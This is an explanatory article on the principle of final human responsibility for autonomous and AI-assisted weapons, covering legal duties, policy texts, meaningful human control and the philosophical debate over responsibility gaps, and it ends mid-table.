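# Human Responsibility for Using Advanced Weapons in War and Crisis

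## Advanced weapons, crises and the law of war

Final human responsibility is the principle that a person, never a machine, is ultimately responsible for the use of a weapon, both in war and in the crises that can lead to war. The debate centres on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, weapons that people aim with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and nuclear weapons. Few governments reject the principle, but they disagree about how much a person must know, decide or be able to stop to satisfy it.

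A soldier with a rifle chooses the target, the place and the moment in a single act. Newer weapons separate these choices. One person activates the weapon, and a sensor determines what it hits, possibly hours later.

### From activation to impact

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that works to protect the victims of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon carries a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, such as the shape of a tank or the radar signature and speed of a warship. Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or radio signals, and it strikes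 when the readings match the profile. The user knows what kind of object the weapon will attack, but not which one or exactly when or where.

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. A land mine that explodes under a footstep fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, although United States policy on such weapons excludes mines. The definition that states meeting in Geneva adopted in September 2026 covers only systems that can kill, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

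The Harpy, which Israel has had since the early 1990s, is a clear example. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its operators launch it towards a region where they expect enemy air defences, and when it detects emissions from the right type of radar, it dives and explodes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) concludes that the Harpy arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Some conventional-looking arms work in a similar way. The ICRC (2016) pointed to missiles and torpedoes that crews fire into an area, where on-board sensors select the target.

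Most autonomous weapons now in service are used for narrow tasks. Close-in guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems on tanks do the same to rockets. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. The ICRC also warns that these limits are loosening as armies buy loitering munitions and swarms and widen the range of targets.

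People select what a remotely piloted weapon strikes, however far away they sit. The pilot and sensor operator of an American MQ-9 Reaper fly the aircraft over a satellite link, study the video, choose the target and release the missile. The aircraft can hold its own course, but automatic navigation does not make it an autonomous weapon. The distinction can be less clear at the very end of a flight. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, piloted it until the final dive, but its guidance could keep pursuing the chosen target after the radio link failed.

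A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person. It need not be attached to a weapon. United States forces use one called the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and uses AI to help mark possible targets. An officer then accepts or rejects each proposed target, and a weapon with no autonomy, such as an ordinary gun or a crewed aircraft, may carry out the strike.

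### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually sort these arrangements by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can approve or stop the attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the three terms to the Pentagon's own categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons. The match is rough, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, but the operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen from the air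 twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones hunt for them one by one, it is hard to say whether the brigade's commander approved those attacks or only the original plan.

The loop terms also describe how people operate a weapon, which its hardware does not determine. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly perform a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya that the Kargu-2 had attacked there on its own, which STM disputes.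 An outsider inspecting such a drone may be unable to tell which arrangement its users chose.

### Three events called "deployment"

People use "deploying" a weapon to mean any of three events. Fielding is the decision to bring a weapon into service. Activation is the decision to switch it on or launch it in an operation. A single attack is the use of force against one target. These events may occur years, hours or seconds before impact, and people of very different rank decide on them.

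The decision to field an advanced weapon belongs to the most senior officials in a defence ministry. The first United States directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military officer, to approve most new kinds before formal development and again before fielding. They had to be satisfied with the testing, training, safeguards and legality. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive all these requirements except the legal review. The directive exempted some classes of weapon from the procedure, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, provided that they did not select humans as targets.

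Commanders in the field are responsible for activating these weapons. The directive required the heads of the combatant commands, who run American operations across whole regions, to include the weapons in their mission planning and to use them only in ways consistent with their testing and approval. These commanders delegate much of their authority to a ship's captain or the commander of a battery. The last stage differs from weapon to weapon.

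| Weapon | Who fields it | Who activates it | What sets off a single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper drone (in the loop) | Defence ministry | Commander who orders the mission | The crew, often after a superior's approval |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode (on the loop) | Defence ministry | Captain or officer on watch | Software, unless the operator stops it |
| Harpy (out of the loop) | Defence ministry | Commander who orders the launch | Software that detects a matching radar |

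Rules of engagement link the levels. They are orders from a government or high command on when, where and against whom forces may open fire, with which weapons, and whose permission they need first. They can be stricter than the law but cannot allow what the law forbids, and they normally preserve a unit's right to defend itself. For example, a captain's rules might permit the automatic mode only inside a set zone and require an admiral's approval for any strike near a city.

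Lawyers disagree about where activation ends and an attack begins, and the answer determines how much the commander must judge in advance. The ICRC considers each strike on a separate target to be a separate attack that starts at activation, because no person makes a choice after that. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon capable of ten strikes would have to judge whether all ten would be lawful before the first.

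### What sets a crisis apart

A crisis is a confrontation, before or during a war, with a high risk of escalation and little time to decide. Leaders may have only minutes of warning. Their information is poor because each side hides its forces and much of what reaches headquarters is incomplete or wrong. They may also fear that the side that strikes second will have little left to strike with. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each government may consider shooting first, without wanting war, only because it suspects the other is considering it too.

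In June 2019, when the United States and Iran were not in open war, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States denied it. President Donald Trump prepared to strike back but, by his own account, called off the attack ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. An automatic response would not have left him time to stop it.

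The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs the conduct of fighting only once an armed conflict exists. On the usual view, any use of armed force between states counts as one. Fighting against an armed group counts only if it reaches a certain intensity and the group has some organisation. Until then, the main rules are human rights law and the United Nations Charter, which forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Some duties also apply in peacetime, such as many states' duty to review whether new weapons are legal.

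Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this scheme. Suppose a government switches on an autonomous air defence system along its border during a crisis, and two days later the system shoots down a foreign aircraft. The shootdown may itself start an armed conflict. If the attack began when the system was switched on, as the ICRC holds, it began before there was an armed conflict to which the law of war could apply. A norm meant for crises therefore cannot rely on the law of war alone.

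### The three duties of an attacker

Once the law of war does apply, anyone who attacks has three main duties.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected. A tank or a warship is military by nature, but a truck may be a lawful target only while it carries troops, and an hour later it may be carrying a fleeing family. A weapon whose target profile is based on the truck's shape would not detect that change.

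The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker should expect to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker makes this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable at the time. No formula settles it, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit and both can change quickly.

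Precautions are the practical steps by which attackers carry out the other two duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and method that spare civilians most, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The duty to call off an attack continues while the attack is under way, so instructions given in advance are not enough to meet it.

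All three duties bind people and states, not machines. The ICRC observes that a state can act only through human beings, and the treaty rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software may measure a radar signal better than any officer, but the officer must still judge whether the measurement is good enough to justify an attack, and is responsible for that judgement.

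The ICRC concludes that because users of an autonomous weapon do not know which object will trigger it, they must make sure before activation that every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and period of operation. In its view, this is feasible only with tight limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about how much of this is already required by existing law, and that disagreement is one of its reasons for seeking a new treaty.

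### How the principle entered policy

The directive that Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed in November 2012 required designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept that standard when it reissued the directive in 2023. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, took up the subject in Geneva. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, followed by a formal Group of Governmental Experts that first met in 2017 and drew up a list of possible principles in 2018. The group added one more in 2019, on the interaction between humans and machines, and that November the treaty's parties endorsed all eleven. The Arms Control Association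 reported that the parties could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument.

The eleven guiding principles are in an annex to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Under the first, the law of war applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. The second comes closest to an agreed statement of final human responsibility. Under it, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Others call for a "responsible chain of human command and control", legal review of new weapons, protection against hacking and theft, and risk assessment during design and testing. Under another, policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. The parties affirmed the list without prejudice to later discussions, and it creates no new legal obligation.

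The second principle does not specify which decision it covers. It refers to "decisions on the use of weapons systems", and under it states should consider responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle. A government could satisfy that wording by placing responsibility with the officials who field a weapon, the commander who activates it, or an operator who approves each attack.

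## What "final human responsibility" means

The states that endorsed the 2019 principles did not have to define "responsibility," a word with at least five meanings that matter for weapons. Suppose a missile from a coastal battery sinks a fishing boat because its software misidentified the boat as a patrol craft.

Many things are causally responsible for the sinking, including the software, the officer who launched the missile, the technician who loaded an outdated target file, and even the current that carried the boat out of its usual waters. A machine can be responsible in this sense, so the principle must be about a different kind of responsibility.

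Moral responsibility makes it fair to blame a person. Philosophers usually hold that it requires the person to have known, or been in a position to know, the likely results of the act, and to have had enough control over what happened. The officer who launched the missile had control. If the technician concealed the state of the file, the officer may have lacked the knowledge, and the technician is to blame instead. An officer who never asked about it has a much weaker excuse.

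Legal responsibility is liability under rules that a court applies, and it only partly follows the moral conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, so an owner may have to pay for damage despite taking every care. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, which they warn political will cannot replace. Holding an officer who lacked real control criminally responsible could be unfair, and a court might well refuse to convict.

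The duties of an office exist before anything goes wrong. A ship's captain must know the condition of its weapons whether or not anyone fires them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will allow the pilot to do what duty requires. A pilot who neglects this and later cannot prevent a collision may be to blame for it, even though by then it was too late to act. Designers have a matching duty not to build systems that make such checks impossible.

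Finally, a state is responsible for unlawful acts of its armed forces and owes compensation for them, even if it never identifies a guilty individual. The fishing boat's owner may be compensated without anyone learning whether a person did wrong. Final human responsibility requires a person to answer for the act, so compensation from the state does not satisfy it.

### Last, highest or not transferable

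"Final" can mean last in time. In this sense, the person finally responsible is the last one to act before the weapon strikes. With a rifle, this is the shooter. With a Harpy, it is whoever launched it, perhaps hours before impact, and with a sea mine, it is the sailor who armed it, perhaps months before.

"Final" can also mean highest in rank, as when President Trump called off the strike on Iran in 2019. Rank brings the authority to overrule others but not necessarily knowledge of the attack. A defence minister may have the highest authority over a weapon and never hear of a particular strike.

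Diplomatic texts usually treat responsibility as non-transferable, so a commander who hands a task to a machine remains responsible for the result. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, applies this principle to states, parties to a conflict and individuals. In *Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's statement of this principle but added that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This objection is serious because, even if responsibility cannot pass to a machine, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

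A lieutenant may press the last button on the orders of an admiral, who relies on a contractor's assurance that the weapon works. The lieutenant acts last, but the admiral has the highest rank. Under the rule against transfer, neither of them can blame the software, but the rule does not divide the responsibility between them.

### Answerability, prior authorisation and approval

Governments and campaigners who support the principle have at least three different requirements in mind.

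- **Answerability:** some person can fairly be held to account for what the weapon did.
- **Prior authorisation:** an identified person released the weapon within limits that this person understood.
- **Approval of each attack:** a person confirms every target before force is used.

The readings range from answerability, which requires the least human involvement before impact, to approval of each attack, which requires the most. But a weapon's users can meet a more demanding reading and still fail a less demanding one.

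An officer who receives a hundred proposed targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. If the officer approves them all without opening a file, a person has confirmed every target, but it is less clear whether anyone is answerable. If the officer had time to read the files, not reading them was negligent and the officer can fairly be blamed. If a superior set a pace that made reading impossible, the officer had little knowledge or control, while the superior never saw the targets and can reply that an officer was checking them. If several officers also share one login and nobody has set limits on the operation, there is no valid prior authorisation either, because no identified person released the weapon within limits that he or she understood.

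Prior authorisation can exist without answerability. Suppose a commander studies the test results of a radar-seeking munition and launches it over an empty desert, limiting it to two hours and one type of radar. A fault that no reasonable test would have revealed sends it into a village 30 kilometres away. The commander understood the limits and kept to them, and nobody else was careless. No one approved the attack on the village, and it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame for it.

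Answerability can also exist alone. Suppose a technician disobeys orders and leaves an air defence gun in automatic mode after repairs, and it shoots down a passing aircraft. Nobody authorised the gun's use or approved the shot, but the technician can fairly be held to account.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" for the human element that it thinks autonomous weapons threaten. Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without clear awareness of what is going on, does not have substantive control. Under the second premise, an officer who approves targets without reviewing them does not have substantive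 control either.

The organisation then proposed four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts while that information is still valid, and can intervene in time if necessary.
- A framework of accountability covers the commander and also the people who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

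Predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A munition that is predictable over open sea may not be predictable over a suburb. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer flight always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's purpose may change.

The standard depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Article 36 reads the law of war as requiring a new human legal judgement for each attack, but it accepts that a single attack can include strikes on several objects. For example, a commander might approve an attack on a group of fighting vehicles in a small, familiar area, and the weapon could then hit them one by one. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about where the weapon will strike. At some point the legal judgement becomes unreasonable, and Article 36 concedes that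 existing law does not specify that point. It fears that autonomy will lead to "attack" being interpreted so broadly that one decision covers a whole operation.

This makes the standard looser than approval of each attack, which requires a person to confirm every target. In its campaign for a ban, Article 36 asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack", which sounds stricter. But this is equivalent to confirming every target only when each attack has a single target.

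Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, were more flexible about intervention in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They wrote that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could intervene in place of a person. An automatic cut-out might therefore count, provided that investigators can identify the people who could have acted but did not.

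Critics call the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states define the elements behind them. That seems right, and it shifts the debate from which adjective to use to how much a person must know. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, cited by the Australian Army Research Centre, conclude that informed action is central to such control. How much information a person needs varies with the circumstances, but it must be enough to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful.

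### Tracking and tracing

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that engineers and officials still lacked a theory of meaningful human control. They took one from two other philosophers, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask when people are responsible for their everyday actions. On that account, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help a stranger sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its operators and its screens as parts of one process through which people act, and they set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over it.

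The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test for this, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. A system that meets the condition would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there. It would also hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to do so.

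A good record is not enough to pass this test. The philosophers describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Software that recognises tanks could have a perfect record in trials for an equally bad reason. Because no sensor is perfect, the philosophers allow people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

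The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

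Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control. In a network of sensors and weapons, it may even be difficult to say whose understanding matters. EJIL: Talk! describes networks in which the components that detect, validate and attack a target may change with the circumstances.

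Neither condition requires a person to be present at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that an operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda, a researcher on military targeting, argues that commanders who follow procedures such as NATO's can keep control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure alone gives busy commanders the understanding that tracing requires.

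The two conditions measure whether a person has control over a weapon, not whether the person uses that control well. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and launches it anyway has meaningful control over it, and that control is a reason to find the commander guilty.

### "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate"

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets no fixed amount of human involvement. According to a 2018 government white paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of war, and the functions of a single weapon. Human judgment in this sense means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, and a decision to launch may be enough.

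The December 2025 draft from Geneva uses a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures that states should take. A person should assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. Those responsible for the weapon should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. It should also have a means of timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, or both.

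States later revised that draft. The group's chair confirmed at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the adopted text requires control and human judgement, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said at the same meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. The terms "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" don't specify who judges what the context requires.

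The American wording permits the most. A commander could release a weapon over a wide area for several days if that suited the mission and the use was lawful, whereas Article 36 would probably find too little control. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but the commander sets both. The American standard does forbid a design that leaves commanders and operators unable to exercise judgement, even if the weapon hits its targets reliably.

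A weapon that learns during a mission and starts to attack a new class of vehicle breaks the December draft's rule on mission parameters. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not by itself exclude such a weapon, but another rule in the directive requires new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates.

Requiring a human to approve each attack would stop a commander from deciding once to strike a column of tanks with a weapon that hits them one after another. Article 36 can accept that decision if the commander knows the area. The same requirement would allow an officer to approve attacks by clicking through files without reading them, which Article 36 rejects. Tracing rules out a weapon whose weaknesses only its unconcerned programmers understand, even if an officer confirms every target. A deliberate war crime can satisfy both tracking and tracing,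 but it is illegal under the December draft, which allows autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war.

### A minefield, a gun and a munition

Suppose a navy lays mines across the approach to an enemy port, and each explodes when its sensors detect the magnetism and engine noise of a large ship. Tracing is easy to satisfy because the officer who ordered the minefield understood the simple device and chose the place. Tracking is harder to satisfy because a mine responds to the hull of a ferry much as it does to that of a troopship. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept changes to the surroundings as a remedy, as when a city gives self-driving cars a lane without cyclists. The navy could likewise publish the minefield's position and turn civilian ships away. But after six months the officer's knowledge of the traffic is out of date, and nobody can intervene unless the mines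 have a timer or a remote switch.

The ship's gun in automatic mode covers a few kilometres for a few minutes, with its operator in the same room. It fires at objects that approach fast on a collision course. At sea, that is a good sign of a missile, but a friendly aircraft on the same path could also trigger the gun. The law of war counts defensive fire as an attack, so a standard requiring human approval of each attack would require an officer to confirm every incoming missile. The other standards permit the automatic mode if the crew understands it and watches the airspace.

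For the munition that searches for radars, much depends on what the commander knew. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among the objects that are military by nature, so the munition is less likely to hit something civilian than a weapon that searches for trucks. But the munition does not detect when an enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital. A commander who launches it against a known air defence battery could meet Article 36's standard. Sending it to find any radar it can would in effect let the machine set its own military objective, which Article 36 rules out.

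| Standard | Minefield | Ship's gun | Radar-seeking munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Met if the officer checked the shipping routes | Met by the captain who chose the mode | Met if the commander checked the area |
| Prior authorisation | Met at first, weaker every month | Met | Met with tight limits |
| Approval of each attack | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Doubtful without a timer or switch | Met | Met only against a known target |
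| Tracking | Not met unless the navy keeps civilian ships out | Mostly met at sea | Partly met |
| Tracing | Met | Met with a trained crew | Met with a trained commander |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The directive excludes mines | Met | Met |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control | Met only with a time limit and a way to disable the mines | Met | Met with limits and self-destruction |

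Requiring a person to approve each attack would forbid all three weapons as navies and armies now use them, while requiring only that someone be answerable for the attack would allow all three, as long as the commander is reasonably careful.

### Two cases

The standards are harder to apply when time or communication fails. Two invented cases, A and B, recur in the discussion that follows.

In case A, a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a narrow strait. Two governments have exchanged threats, but neither has declared war or opened fire. Six objects then appear on the frigate's radar, low over the water, 25 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in less than 90 seconds. The captain can switch the ship's defences to automatic or have an officer approve each shot. A civilian air route crosses the strait. The frigate also carries missiles that could destroy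 the launch site on the coast.

An officer who takes ten seconds to confirm each target needs a minute for all six, which leaves little time to shoot. Prior authorisation is feasible if, on entering the strait, the captain decided when to use the automatic mode and set limits on height, speed and direction that exclude airliners. Firing at the launch site could start a war. It is a separate decision, and the approaching missiles do not require anyone to make it within 90 seconds.

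In case B, the war has already begun. A crew is flying an attack drone towards trucks towing enemy artillery along a road near a town. Four kilometres short of the road, jamming cuts the radio link. The crew has approved the mission but has not yet chosen a truck, so the attack can go ahead only if the drone selects its target alone. Its software can recognise that type of truck. The drone can also turn back or crash in an empty field, depending on what someone set before take-off. Families are leaving the town, some of them in similar trucks.

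If a human must approve each attack, the mission ends when the link fails. If prior authorisation is enough, the drone may continue only if a commander foresaw the jamming and released it to do so within limits of place, time and target that he or she understood. A factory setting that nobody looked at would not count. The crew also do not face an emergency like the frigate's, because they are safe at a distance and lose only a drone if it turns back, although the artillery may go on shelling their own side.

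## Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible

Answerability is the least demanding reading of final human responsibility, but some philosophers argue that no one can be answerable for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, however careful its users are. Their critics think that someone is responsible in nearly every case, and that the hard part is identifying that person and having a law that applies to them.

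### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from work on civilian technology. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the ordinary way of dividing responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. The maker describes in a manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual controls the machine and is responsible for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

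Machines that learn disrupt this division. In one of Matthias's examples, lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower leave an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Such systems learn by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of their normal operation. If they use neural networks, engineers cannot inspect what they have learned and can only test them and observe their behaviour. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them. He thought society could not do without the machines, so he wanted morality and law to adapt.

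A weapon's software can be opaque without continuing to learn. If a manufacturer trains recognition software and then freezes it, nobody can trace how it reaches its results, but testers can examine the exact version that will be used. Matthias's argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning during its mission.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, carried the problem into war and drew a harsher conclusion. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face one here. His argument runs as follows:

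1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers are not responsible for what an autonomous machine chooses for itself.
3. The commander who sent the machine is not responsible for those choices either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. An army may therefore not use such a machine.

Sparrow based the need for a responsible person mainly on respect. If nobody answers for killing our enemies, he wrote, we treat them "like vermin". He also held that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Without someone responsible, there would be nobody to prosecute, and wars would become worse. He accepted that accidents happen in any war and did not demand a culprit for every death. But he objected to weapons, including anti-personnel mines, whose nature makes it *typically* impossible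 to find anyone responsible.

Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer accepts the risk. A machine that learns from its surroundings will also eventually make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

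Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepted this for the weapons of 2007, but he thought it would be unfair once a machine really chose its own targets, because the commander's orders would then influence what the machine did without determining it.

On his account, punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that moves us to sympathy, and to remorse if it turns out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

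Sparrow compared such a machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to bear the blame. An army that uses such machines must either hold no one responsible for the harm to its victims or punish an officer unfairly.

The argument depends on how independent the machine is. The Harpy dives at radars because people built it to, and it has no goals of its own. The drone in case B, which recognises one type of truck, is hardly more independent. Sparrow's original argument covers neither weapon, and extending it to them requires Matthias's broader claim that unpredictability alone can remove responsibility.

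### Those who arm the machine

Sparrow's argument is most open to criticism in its comparison with child soldiers. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, point to the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They hold that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a deadly tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and stay at home, even if the learner is almost competent.

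The same reasoning applies to anyone who releases a weapon they know is unpredictable. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases at least one person is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it.

Another reply is that Sparrow's in-between machine may be impossible. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) disputes the responsibility gap, and Robillard later argued that an autonomous weapon is either a socially constructed institution or a genuine agent. In the first case, the people who made and run it are responsible, and in the second, the weapon can presumably answer for itself. The child soldier example suggests that this division is too simple, because agency comes in degrees, but nobody has shown that any present weapon has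 even as much agency as a child.

Blaming whoever released the weapon works best when the weapon is unreliable, a limit that supporters of this approach seldom stress. A commander who releases a drone that hits the wrong vehicle one time in five has plainly done wrong. But if the drone errs once in ten thousand attacks and the commander has good reason to use it, the release looks reasonable. If the drone then kills a family by mistake, it is unclear what the commander did wrong.

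### Control over a risk

Sparrow and Matthias both assume that people are responsible only for what they control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that assumption for the sake of argument and asks what a commander controls. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order.

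By this test, the commander in case B does not control whether the drone hits a particular truck, because with slightly different traffic it would have selected another truck or none. But the commander does control whether the drone puts anyone on that road at risk, because without the order it would stay on the ground. Nobody would excuse someone who set off a device that kills one of two prisoners at random on the grounds that they did not control which one died.

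Unlike the person with the prisoners, who wants to kill, the commander hopes to hit artillery. Control over a risk therefore makes the commander answerable, owing an explanation and perhaps an apology, but whether he or she deserves blame depends on the size of the risk, the reasons for taking it and what the commander knew.

Matthias had anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help to assign responsibility. He is right that a failure rate does not identify who is at fault for a particular failure. But a commander who knows the rate knows enough to decide whether to accept the risk, and can be asked to justify that decision.

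The reply is weaker where nobody knows the rate. Testers may have measured it on a desert range, and it may be different when the drone flies over a road full of refugees. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, warns that it would be very hard to determine and prove how much a commander should have known about complex software that other people trained. The blame may then belong to the officials who fielded the weapon without finding out the rate in the conditions where it would be used.

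### Deaths that nobody had to prevent

Simpson and Müller admit that one gap remains, and they defend it. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load, range of temperatures and strength of earthquake. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But nobody is to blame if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years and the money needed to strengthen it against such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

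The reliability that morality requires of a system can be called its tolerance level. If a weapon meets that level and still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody is to blame. Somebody may still owe compensation, as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a known but rare side effect.

Patients and drivers benefit from drugs and bridges, but civilians under attack seem to gain nothing from a robot. The attacker's soldiers stay at home, and the risk appears to shift to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, and add a policy of their own, to show when shifting a risk is unfair. In the example, twenty million people each face a small risk of death, which a government can change.

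| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
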